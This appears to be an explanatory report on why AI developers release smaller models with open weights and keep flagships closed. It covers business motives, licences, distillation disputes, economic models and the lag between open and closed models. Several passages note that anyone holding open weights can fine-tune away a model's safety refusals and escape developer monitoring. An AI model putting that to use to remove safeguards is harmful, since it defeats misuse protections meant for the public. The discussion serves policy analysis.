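# How open releases of smaller models affect competition and safety practice at frontier AI labs

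## Which models are released openly and which stay closed

A trained large language model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to text. Anyone with the file and a strong enough computer can run the model. A developer can keep the file and sell access to the model over the internet, or it can publish the file. Some of the largest AI companies do both. Google sells access to its Gemini models and gives away smaller ones under the name Gemma. OpenAI does the same with GPT and gpt-oss, and Meta with Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer.

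A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can change its service the same day, but it cannot change or recall copies of an open model that others have downloaded. Most of the safety work on an open model therefore has to happen before release, when the company is also watching what its rivals are publishing. People who study the industry disagree on whether this rivalry makes companies test more or less.

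### The basic terms

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Open source is a stricter standard that also requires the code and information on the training data. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, come close to meeting it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard by one of the people who built OLMo, lists them among the few families released with weights, data and code together. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

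Most of the models that newspapers call open source are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires. Scientists cannot rebuild a model without its data and code, but their absence matters much less to somebody who wants to misuse it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that access to the weights is the key to repurposing a model, so the governance problem lies in the weights.

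A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. Users of Anthropic's Claude, for example, send text to a server and receive an answer, but they don't get the model's weights. A flagship is the strongest model a developer offers at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra in late 2026. A smaller model is well below the same developer's flagship in size and ability, and is often small enough to run on a single computer. A typical example is Google's Gemma 4 12B, which has 12 billion parameters. Lacombe and Martins (2026) present it as a model for laptops in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*.

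Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which can change what the model does or refuses to do. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that sorts messages according to a written policy. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meta used distillation to make Muse Glimmer.

### How a smaller model comes out of a larger one

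The simplest way to make a smaller model is to train one with fewer parameters. This shrinks the file and reduces the computing needed for training and for each answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger version of gpt-oss took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 processor-hours, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. Smaller models are usually less capable, although parameter count is only a rough guide to ability.

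A company with a flagship model can make a small model more capable than its size would suggest by reusing what it learned from the large one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes Gemma as a lightweight family "built from the same technology" as Gemini. OpenAI says it removed hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, from gpt-oss's training text with filters first used for GPT-4o, an older closed model. It says it then trained the model to reason step by step, using reinforcement learning methods similar to those behind o3, then one of its strongest closed models. On OpenAI's main benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a smaller closed model of the same generation as o3.

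Meta first trained Muse Glimmer on data generated by its flagship model, Muse Spark, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). A second round of training improved the model's handling of long prompts and reasoning tasks, and a third prepared it to work as an agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps. Meta then compressed each weight to four bits, which cut the memory requirement from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card.

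Releasing a smaller model openly does not oblige a company to reveal how its flagship works. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports an observation by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI built gpt-oss only from architectural components that were already public. The company could thus release a useful model and keep the design of its best ones secret. A company can also publish a model's weights without publishing the method used to produce them.

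Open models often carry two parameter counts, and confusing them leads to bad comparisons. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for instance, has 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. The difference comes from a design called a mixture of experts. In most layers of such a model the weights form many separate blocks, the "experts", and a small component, the router, picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). In gpt-oss-120b each of these layers has 128 experts. The router gives every expert a score $r_i$, keeps the set $T$ of the four highest, and combines their outputs $E_i(x)$ in proportion to the scores:

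$$y=\sum_{i\in T}p_i\,E_i(x),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in T}e^{r_j}}$$

The model does not use the other 124 experts for that token. According to the published figures for gpt-oss-120b, its experts hold 114.7 billion parameters, and using four out of 128 means using about 3.6 billion of them. The attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another and run for every token, add almost 1 billion. The final layer, which turns the result back into words, adds about 0.6 billion. In total, 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters are active.

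A mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, since any expert may be used next, but the computing needed for each word depends on the number of active parameters. Such a model can therefore be very large and still fairly fast on hardware with enough memory. OpenAI stored most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits each so that the model would fit on one 80-gigabyte processor. The 20-billion-parameter version needs 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a good laptop has.

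### Who publishes what

The table gives the position of seven developers. Its entries for the flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based on the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) ranked a Gemini 4 model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Developer | Flagship | Latest general open model | Parameters | Licence | Released |
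|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 | Gemma 4 12B | 12B | Apache 2.0 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 116.8B total, 5.1B active; 20.9B total, 3.6B active | Apache 2.0 | August 2025 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark Open | 816B total, 42B active | Muse Model License | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | None | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen Max series | Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | Apache 2.0 | By August 2026 |
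| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (as of 2025) | Mistral Large 3 | 675B total, 41B active | Apache 2.0 | December 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4 series | Grok 2.5 | About 270B total | Grok 2 Community License | August 2025 |

The last three rows are less certain than the others because Alibaba, Mistral and xAI may have published newer weights since the releases listed. Qwen3.6-27B was available by August 2026, when Meta compared Muse Glimmer with it, and the Mistral and xAI releases date from 2025.

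Google is still releasing open models, though its recent ones are specialized. In the first days of December 2026 it released MedGemma 2 and CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) calls MedGemma 2 Google's most advanced open model for healthcare. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes CellGemma as a Gemma 4 model, which suggests that Google had no newer general-purpose open family to build on.

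OpenAI appears to have released no general open model since gpt-oss, though it has published specialist ones. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a message-sorting model in October, and LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* lists a 2026 tool for finding personal information in text. But gpt-oss is OpenAI's only entry in Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models, which runs to August 2026, and the newest items in OpenAI's own list of releases, up to early November, are closed products. On OpenAI's forum for open models, a thread of pleas for the company to open the weights of its 5.6 Sol model was still active on 25 November 2026. None of these sources confirms that there was no such release, but a new general open model from OpenAI would be hard to miss.

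Meta kept its promise to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but later than it had said. When it released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, it said it would open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. It released them a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same model. The open version probably behaves differently from the closed one, because Meta gave it additional safety training.

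Models described as open come with different licences. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell a model. It covers gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Muse Glimmer. Muse Spark Open has a more restrictive licence. Lambert notes that companies selling access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta above a threshold of $20 million, and that Muse licences also include rules on acceptable use. He does not consider licences with such conditions open source, and adds that many of the conditions have never been tested in court.

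### Three patterns of release

People debating open models tend to treat three different decisions as one. In the first, a company gives away a smaller, weaker model and keeps selling its best model, which stays closed. Gemma, gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer are examples. Companies do this for partly commercial reasons.

Some labs also open an old flagship after releasing its replacement. Meta did this with Muse Spark Open, which is not a small model, at 816 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described the original Muse Spark, at its launch in April 2026, as Meta's first model without open weights. By October Meta had a better model, Muse Wonder. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), a news digest and not the strongest source, reports that Meta acknowledged Muse Spark Open fell short of Muse Wonder, which had come out three days earlier.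 Muse Wonder must be closed, because Meta advertises the weaker Muse Spark Open as the most capable open-weight model in the United States. xAI did the same after a much longer wait, releasing Grok 2.5 openly in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already on sale.

The remaining pattern is to release the strongest model openly right away. Meta did this with Llama 3.1 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it with R1 in January 2025. The free model then competes directly with the developer's own paid service. Companies known for this approach do not always follow it strictly. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid service first and promised to release the full weights later (Willison, 2026).

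Meta has tried all of these within about two years, so knowing that it supports open source does little to predict what it will do with its next model. The distinction also matters for risk, because a company that opens a smaller model or an old flagship has usually had a stronger model in use for some time and knows roughly what the weaker one can do. A company that opens its strongest model right away doesn't have that experience. The strongest models are mostly closed. In the Artificial Analysis ranking that Mozilla reproduced for 1 September 2026, closed models took the first four places and open ones the next four.

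### What changes once the weights are out

A developer that releases a model openly most obviously loses the ability to recall it. People can copy the file and pass it on, and those copies remain after the developer deletes the original from its page. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports more than one billion downloads of Gemma models by August 2026. The same person or server may download a model many times, so this isn't a count of users, but no company could trace that many copies, let alone retrieve them.

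After an open release, the developer also can't see what people do with the model. With a closed model, every request passes through the company's computers, where it can look for signs of an attack and cut off an account. OpenAI relies on these controls for its most capable systems. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and it tied the release to stronger safeguards. It can do nothing comparable for gpt-oss. OpenAI tells users that these models are designed for infrastructure the users control, and that users must manage the models themselves.

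Developers can't force users of an open model to update it. If researchers find a way to extract dangerous instructions from a closed model, its developer can alter the model or put a filter in front of it, and the change applies to every user. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the people who most want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

The last change is that anyone who downloads the weights can alter the model's refusals through further training. A model declines to help with a weapon because of its training, and the results of that training are stored in those weights. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card for gpt-oss that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals" or optimise the models directly for harm, and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Özcan and colleagues say the cost and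 effort of such fine-tuning are minimal. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through small changes that standard tests often failed to catch.

A licence is a poor substitute for these lost controls. In the terms for the first three generations of Gemma, Google reserved the right to restrict use remotely, which would be hard to do for a model on an offline laptop. Google dropped the clause when it moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese users used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

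Some control survives because many people use open models through a hosting company. Muse Spark Open was available on its first day through seven hosts, including Groq and Together AI. A host can monitor requests or block customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. But the host decides whether to do so, and a user who dislikes the rules can move to another host or to private hardware. Size used to be a barrier to running models on private hardware, but now the barrier is money. Meta runs Muse Spark Open on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory.

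### What safety practice covers

Safety practice means the steps a developer takes to address the risks of a release: testing, outside review, safeguards, documentation, and deciding whether to delay or withhold the model. A developer can spread this work over the life of a closed model, but before releasing an open one it must complete any work that depends on its control of the model.

The release of gpt-oss included most of the components. OpenAI filtered the training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. It tested the larger model against the thresholds in its safety framework, the published rules that set which abilities a company tests for and which safeguards each level requires. It also fine-tuned the model for harmful ability to see how far a capable attacker might get, and took comments from outside experts on this test. An internal advisory group reviewed the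 results before the release, and OpenAI published them in the model card.

Documentation is the part of a release most likely to be late. When Meta released its Llama 4 models with open weights in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework, and Özcan and colleagues complained about this at the time. Meta did better with Muse Spark Open, stating that the model met the framework's thresholds for release and posting detailed results in a model card. But on the day it released the weights, the full evaluation report was still "available soon", so any faults outside experts found in the report would come too late to affect the decision it was meant to support.

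## Why developers give smaller models away

On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman emailed the company's board about open source. He proposed releasing a language model that could run on consumer hardware and was roughly as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He wanted to do this "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, a London startup that had just released a popular image generator for free. He reasoned that this would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email became public in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage.

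A startup has to persuade investors that customers will pay for its model, which is hard if a comparable model is free. OpenAI would have given up little by giving away a smaller model, because it was already preparing GPT-4. But the plan depended on releasing the model early, since a free model can only discourage projects that nobody has funded yet.

Others at OpenAI shared Altman's worry. For *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Heath (2026) reviewed thousands of pages of evidence unsealed that January. According to a copy of his column, techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, OpenAI's leaders were quite concerned about Stability AI in 2022, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever complained in a text message that OpenAI was treating open source as "a side show".

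After the email, OpenAI released no open language model for almost three years. Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, and by the time OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, there were many free models at the level of GPT-3 and well above it, so gpt-oss could hardly have discouraged anyone from making one. The email is good evidence of how OpenAI's chief executive thought about open releases in 2022, but weak evidence of why the company released gpt-oss. The plan probably wouldn't have worked anyway, since Llama did not stop the French company Mistral from raising money a few months later and publishing its own models.

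### Lowering the price of what rivals sell

Releasing a model's weights also hurts rivals that sell a comparable closed model. Any hosting company can then offer the released model, and competition between hosts pushes its price down towards the cost of the computing. The rivals have to cut their own prices or lose customers.

This is an old strategy in the software industry. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, cites what the investor Bill Gurley wrote in 2011 about Android and Chrome, which Google gives away. Gurley thought Google wanted to make every layer of software between itself and the consumer free, so that no other company could get between people and its search engine, which made its money. He thought Google had no plan to profit from Android or Chrome themselves.

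Meta is well placed to do the same with language models, because it earns its money from advertising. *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that other labs' pricing "has very high margins", and notes that Meta and Google can subsidise their models in a way that labs that depend on selling access cannot. But Meta can also undercut its rivals without releasing open weights. The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts* describes Meta doing so with the closed version of Muse Spark 1.2, whose cheapest tier cost 20 cents per million output tokens for users who let Meta have their data. A discount is easier to control than an open release because Meta can withdraw it, but Meta has to pay for the computing behind every discounted answer, whereas the users of an open model pay for their own.

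Giving a model away can hurt a rival more than the company that releases it, as in this invented example. Suppose a developer sells 200 units of a mid-tier service at a margin of $1.50 each and 500 units of its flagship at a margin of $8 each. A rival sells 1,000 units of a similar mid-tier service, also at a margin of $1.50. The developer then publishes the weights of a mid-tier model. The margin on mid-tier services falls to $0.10 for everyone, and 5% of the developer's flagship customers decide that the free model is good enough.

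The rival loses $1.40 on each of 1,000 units, or $1,400. The releaser loses $1.40 on each of 200 units, or $280. It also loses 25 flagship sales at $8 each, or $200, for a total loss of $480. Each row of the table below changes only one number.

| Change | Rival loses | Releaser loses | The releaser loses more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,400 | $480 | – |
| 30% of flagship customers leave | $1,400 | $1,480 | more than 28% leave |
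| Releaser sells 900 mid-tier units | $1,400 | $1,460 | it sells more than 857 |
| Releaser sells 3,000 flagship units | $1,400 | $1,480 | it sells more than 2,800 |
| The mid-tier margin was already down to $0.30 | $200 | $240 | the margin was below $0.35 |

Companies pick a smaller model to give away because the share of flagship customers who leave (second row) depends mostly on how close the free model comes to the flagship, and the releaser can choose that gap. The last row matters most in 2026. If other free models have already pushed the price down, a new release can't reduce margins much further, but the releaser still risks its own flagship sales. The price motive should therefore be weakest where good open models are already plentiful.

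Even in the first row, the releaser is $480 worse off, and hurting a rival doesn't itself earn anything back. The release only pays if it brings in at least $480 some other way, for instance through 60 new flagship customers or because the weakened rival can't afford to train its next model. The example also leaves out the cost of making the free model. Lambert thinks this cost is a serious problem for the whole strategy, because taking part at a high level costs billions of dollars. Frontier models do cost that much, but a smaller model is largely a by-product of developing them. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rent of $2 per hour, not counting the research behind it.

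### Developers, chips and cloud services

Most of the other motives concern how a developer could recover the lost revenue. The clearest case is Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI models run on. Anyone who downloads one of its Nemotron models needs hardware to run it. Lambert says Nvidia has "the one great reason to be open", since it sells more processors to people building on open models and learns from them what to make next. He can't think of another company with a reason as obvious. Nvidia also has little to lose, because it doesn't depend on selling access to a closed flagship model.

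Cloud companies have a weaker version of the same motive. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Alibaba publishes Qwen models and charges for running them on its own servers. Customers could run the same weights elsewhere, but many don't want the trouble. Lambert sees the same pattern at Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose paid coding plans are in high demand even though their models are free to download.

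A company benefits from attracting developers even before they pay anything. One good model can get a lot of usage without a sales team or a marketing campaign, and people who have built a product around a model family have some reason to stay with it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen by August 2026, according to Xu and colleagues. This shows that developers are experimenting with Qwen on a large scale, but many derivatives are hobby projects, and the count is weak evidence of market share. Google wants the same kind of following for Gemma. Lambert, writing in March 2026, before Gemma 4 12B came out, thought Gemma was a major step down in quality from Qwen.

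Small models can also reach customers whom a flagship can't. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) describes Muse Glimmer as an attempt to meet demand for AI that runs on people's devices. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants where privacy matters. A law firm that refuses to send its documents to an outside server wouldn't buy access to a flagship anyway, so the developer loses no sale by offering it a free model. The developer also saves computing power when people run a small model at home.

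A free small model might even increase sales of a large one. Lambert expects the most successful open models to be helpers for closed agents. The large model would plan the work and hand repetitive parts to a small one that is ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper. If he is right, the 5% loss in the example could become a gain. But he also says almost nobody is building such models yet, and developers still advertise small models with scores on general tests.

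### Reputation and recruiting

In an OpenAI email of 2 January 2016, quoted in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, Sutskever was frank about the reputational motive for openness. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. Researchers like to publish, and the best of them can choose where they work. Sutskever was writing about sharing research, before OpenAI had any large model whose weights it could have released, but the same reasoning applies to weights.

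A company that has fallen behind has more to gain in reputation from an open release than a leader does. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta may have returned to open weights to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it also wants to reassure investors. This is a journalist's reading of Meta's position. It is plausible but hard to test, because reputation could be used to explain almost any free product.

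### Chinese models and Meta's return to open weights

Chinese companies supply many of the best open models, and businesses use them because they are cheap. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. The ranking exaggerates the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers shop around and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic aren't counted. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that for routine work cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones. His employer promotes open source, but a price difference of that size is still hard for any seller to ignore.

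American companies could respond by cutting prices, staying ahead with better closed models, or publishing open models themselves. Lambert dates the current wave of interest in open models to the success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss seven months later. The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to China but doesn't prove it.

Meta's case is better documented but more complicated. It built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models. In July 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg had begun warning about the risks of superintelligence and saying that Meta must be careful about what it open-sources. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama* describes it as the first product of Meta's nine-month-old Superintelligence Labs, strong on some health and image tests but behind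 its rivals in coding.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and published Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. His main argument is that superintelligence would be dangerous in the hands of a few companies, governments or individuals, and that the remedy is to give it to everyone, so that people and institutions keep each other in check. For example, he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He also argues that attackers with powerful AI are less of a threat to computer security if all the defenders have it too.

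Zuckerberg also gives a national reason for open releases. He expects open models to make up a large part of the world's AI use and wants them to come from the United States and its allies. He opposes restricting foreign open models and instead wants the US government to remove obstacles for American developers, above all limits on the data they may train on. He warns that any policy delaying American releases, even by a month, could endanger the country's lead. To keep releases fast, he proposes that labs give the government early versions of their models during training so that it can secure critical systems in advance.

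This argument fits Meta's releases rather badly. It is about the most powerful AI, but Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model for a personal computer, and owning a copy does nothing to balance the power of a company with a far stronger model. Muse Spark Open fits better, but Meta kept the even stronger Muse Wonder closed. Zuckerberg could answer that he promised only "some open source models", and that selling cheap access also puts AI in people's hands. That answer is consistent, but OpenAI could give the same defense, since it offers ChatGPT free to anyone.

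Moonshot's Kimi K3 can't have caused Meta's plan to return to open weights, though it may have affected what Meta released and how heavily Meta promoted it. Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on some tests, came out in July 2026, a few weeks before Meta announced its return. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that Axios had already reported in April that Meta would resume some open releases. In his essay, Zuckerberg attributes the timing to Superintelligence Labs now being up and running. Chinese competition in general remains a likely motive, since he spends much of the essay on it.

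Zuckerberg also wrote in the essay that he should not be the only person deciding how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He controls Meta through his shares, which limits the directors' independence, but a written standard at least gives them something they can refuse to approve.

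### The dispute over distillation

Zuckerberg's most contentious demand concerns distillation. A company that wants to catch up can buy access to a rival's best model, send it a great many questions and train its own model on the answers. This doesn't require the rival's weights, so keeping a model closed gives only partial protection. Terms of service can ban the practice, but the ban is hard to enforce because the questions can look like those of ordinary customers.

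ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2026, and that the Trump administration promised to crack down on Chinese companies that use it to extract features of American models. Ars Technica adds that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation and Chinese open models. They complain that a rival can copy in months what cost them a fortune to develop, and then give the result away.

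Zuckerberg disagrees. He defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and argues that the United States cannot lead if its own developers are not allowed to do so. He also points out that all AI models are derived from human knowledge. It is awkward for a company that trained its model on other people's writing, often without asking, to object when others train on its model's output. Opponents of distillation can reply that it copies a finished product and competes directly with it.

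Both positions suit the companies that hold them. Meta has been behind and would gain from learning freely from the leaders' models, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have their models copied. Nobody objects to a company distilling its own models, which is how Meta made Muse Glimmer, or to distilling a model whose owner allows it.

How much distillation helps is uncertain. Lambert thinks it improves quality "a bit" and is becoming harder. A developer copying a chatbot could train on its whole answers. For a coding agent, the valuable parts are the practice environments in which the model learned and the instructions that set up its tasks, and the leading labs can hide both. If he is right, rivals will quickly copy a model's ability to answer ordinary questions but take longer to copy its ability to do long, complicated work. A developer would then lose less by giving away a model that is good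 at answering ordinary questions, because rivals would soon match it anyway.

### What economic models predict

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, consider a developer with a general model and a specialist firm that adapts it for some purpose. The developer picks a level of openness $\omega$ between 0, where it releases nothing, and 1, where everything is public. The model starts with performance $\alpha_0$ and the specialist improves it to $\alpha_1$. Without regulation, the developer's payoff is

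$$U=\big(\epsilon\,\omega+\delta(1-\omega)\big)\alpha_1-\alpha_0\,\omega-c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega)$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures the gain in reputation from openness, and $\delta$ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model. The term $\alpha_0\omega$ is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, including managing safety risks. The last term is the cost of running the model for customers, which users pay when the model is open.

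With $\delta$ held fixed, a fully open model brings the developer $\epsilon\alpha_1-\alpha_0$. An almost closed one brings about $(\delta-c)\alpha_0$, because the specialist can improve it very little. With the invented values $\epsilon=0.3$, $\delta=0.5$ and $c=0.1$, the specialist adds 0.45 to the performance of a fully open model. A weak model with $\alpha_0=0.05$ is then worth 0.10 to the developer if open and 0.02 if closed, while a strong model with $\alpha_0=1$ is worth −0.57 if open and 0.40 if closed. The developer therefore opens the weak model and keeps the strong one closed.

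In the full model, developers often make weak AI models only partly open, but they are still more open with weak models than with strong ones. Qiu and colleagues say this matches what companies do, citing Google's weaker open models and strong closed ones. The match is encouraging, but they partly assumed the result by making the cost of openness rise with an AI model's performance, which by itself discourages opening strong models.

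Xu and colleagues add a competitor. In the November 2026 version of their paper, a developer sells a model to a firm that builds an application on it, and a rival developer appears in a second period. Openness makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more. It also spreads public tools and knowledge that make the rival's model easier to adopt later. Meanwhile the customer gains experience that is useful only with the first developer's model. The customer stays if

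$$kQ_1\ge\eta_1$$

where $\eta_1$ is the first developer's openness, $Q_1$ is how much the customer used the model in the first period, and $k$ is how much that experience reduces later costs. The first developer has three strategies worth considering. "Harvest" means full openness and a high fee, and then letting the customer go. "Defend" means a high fee with restricted openness, so that the customer stays. "Dominate" means a low fee and somewhat more openness, so that the customer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay anyway.

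In one set of illustrative values in the paper, the maximum openness is 0.55. The paper's formulas then give a profit of about 24.8 for Harvest, 36.1 for Defend at an openness of 0.32, and 25.9 for Dominate at an openness of 0.38. Defend is the most profitable, so the developer restricts openness to 0.32. In another set, the developer prefers Harvest when $k$ is small, because keeping the customer would mean giving up too much current revenue. With these values, openness falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable.

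A law requiring full openness can backfire. If a developer was charging a low fee to keep its customer and the law means it no longer can, it may raise the fee. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap, and it can disappear if customers' experience carries over to other models.

Neither model bears much on Altman's email. Qiu and colleagues model only one developer, so it has no rival to deter. In the main version of Xu and colleagues' model, the rival enters whatever the first developer does, although an appendix makes entry a choice. They also assume that the two developers' models are equally capable and that each developer has a single product, so their analysis doesn't cover a company that opens a small model to protect a large one. On the separate question of safety spending, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a model's provider may invest too little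 because others receive part of the benefit.

### Why the flagship stays closed

In the invented example, the releaser earned $8 on each of 500 flagship sales. If it had published the flagship's weights and that margin had also fallen to $0.10, it would have lost $3,950 on the flagship alone, more than eight times its loss from releasing the mid-tier model. Lambert calls publishing the weights of a model sold by the query "business suicide". He thinks this is becoming slightly less true as companies earn more from products built around a model, such as the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. A company that sells the whole tool might some day be able to give away the model inside it.

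Developers also want to keep their lead over rivals. Zuckerberg wrote that rivals copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people want the best model available. Publishing that model's weights would shorten the lead, because competitors could study the design directly and distil the model without paying for access or risking a ban. Developers have investors to consider too. Axios noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative.

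Companies usually mention safety too. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance when the company kept Muse Wonder closed. The concern may well be sincere, since misuse of the strongest model would do the most damage. But commercial and safety reasons both favour keeping the flagship closed, so the decision alone can't show which mattered. The role of safety would be clearer if a company withheld a small model despite strong commercial reasons to release it.

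Anthropic has released no general open model of any size, and its business explains much of this. It has no advertising income and sells no chips, so a fall in the price of models hurts it more than it hurts Meta or Nvidia. It has also built its reputation on safety, and an open release would mean giving up the monitoring it relies on to catch misuse. This is an inference from Anthropic's position, and OpenAI's behaviour counts against it. OpenAI also makes most of its money from selling access and subscriptions, yet it released gpt-oss. But it appears to have published only specialised models since then, so the two companies differ less than that release suggests.

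Anthropic stays out of open releases, but according to a headline in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, it opposes a ban on open models and supports safety testing for all models. A testing requirement would also suit Anthropic commercially, because it already tests its own models and many of its cheaper competitors would have to do more testing.

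## How far open models trail closed flagships

While companies keep their strongest models closed, a dangerous ability will usually appear in a closed flagship before it reaches open models. The capability lag is the time open models take to match what the best closed models could do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats this lag as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the closed model have that long to act before attackers may get the same ability without safeguards.

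Published estimates run from 2 months to 18. Much of the spread comes from how people measure the lag and which models they compare.

### How to measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the days between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it on the day its weights come out. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

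By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day and shrinks when somebody publishes a stronger open model. An average over many days is therefore longer than the lags on release days, which make the news. Raschka's release-day lags also vary a lot: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Ergo came out on 1 December 2026 and is now the highest-scoring American open model on this index.

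The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It had earlier found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 estimate uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

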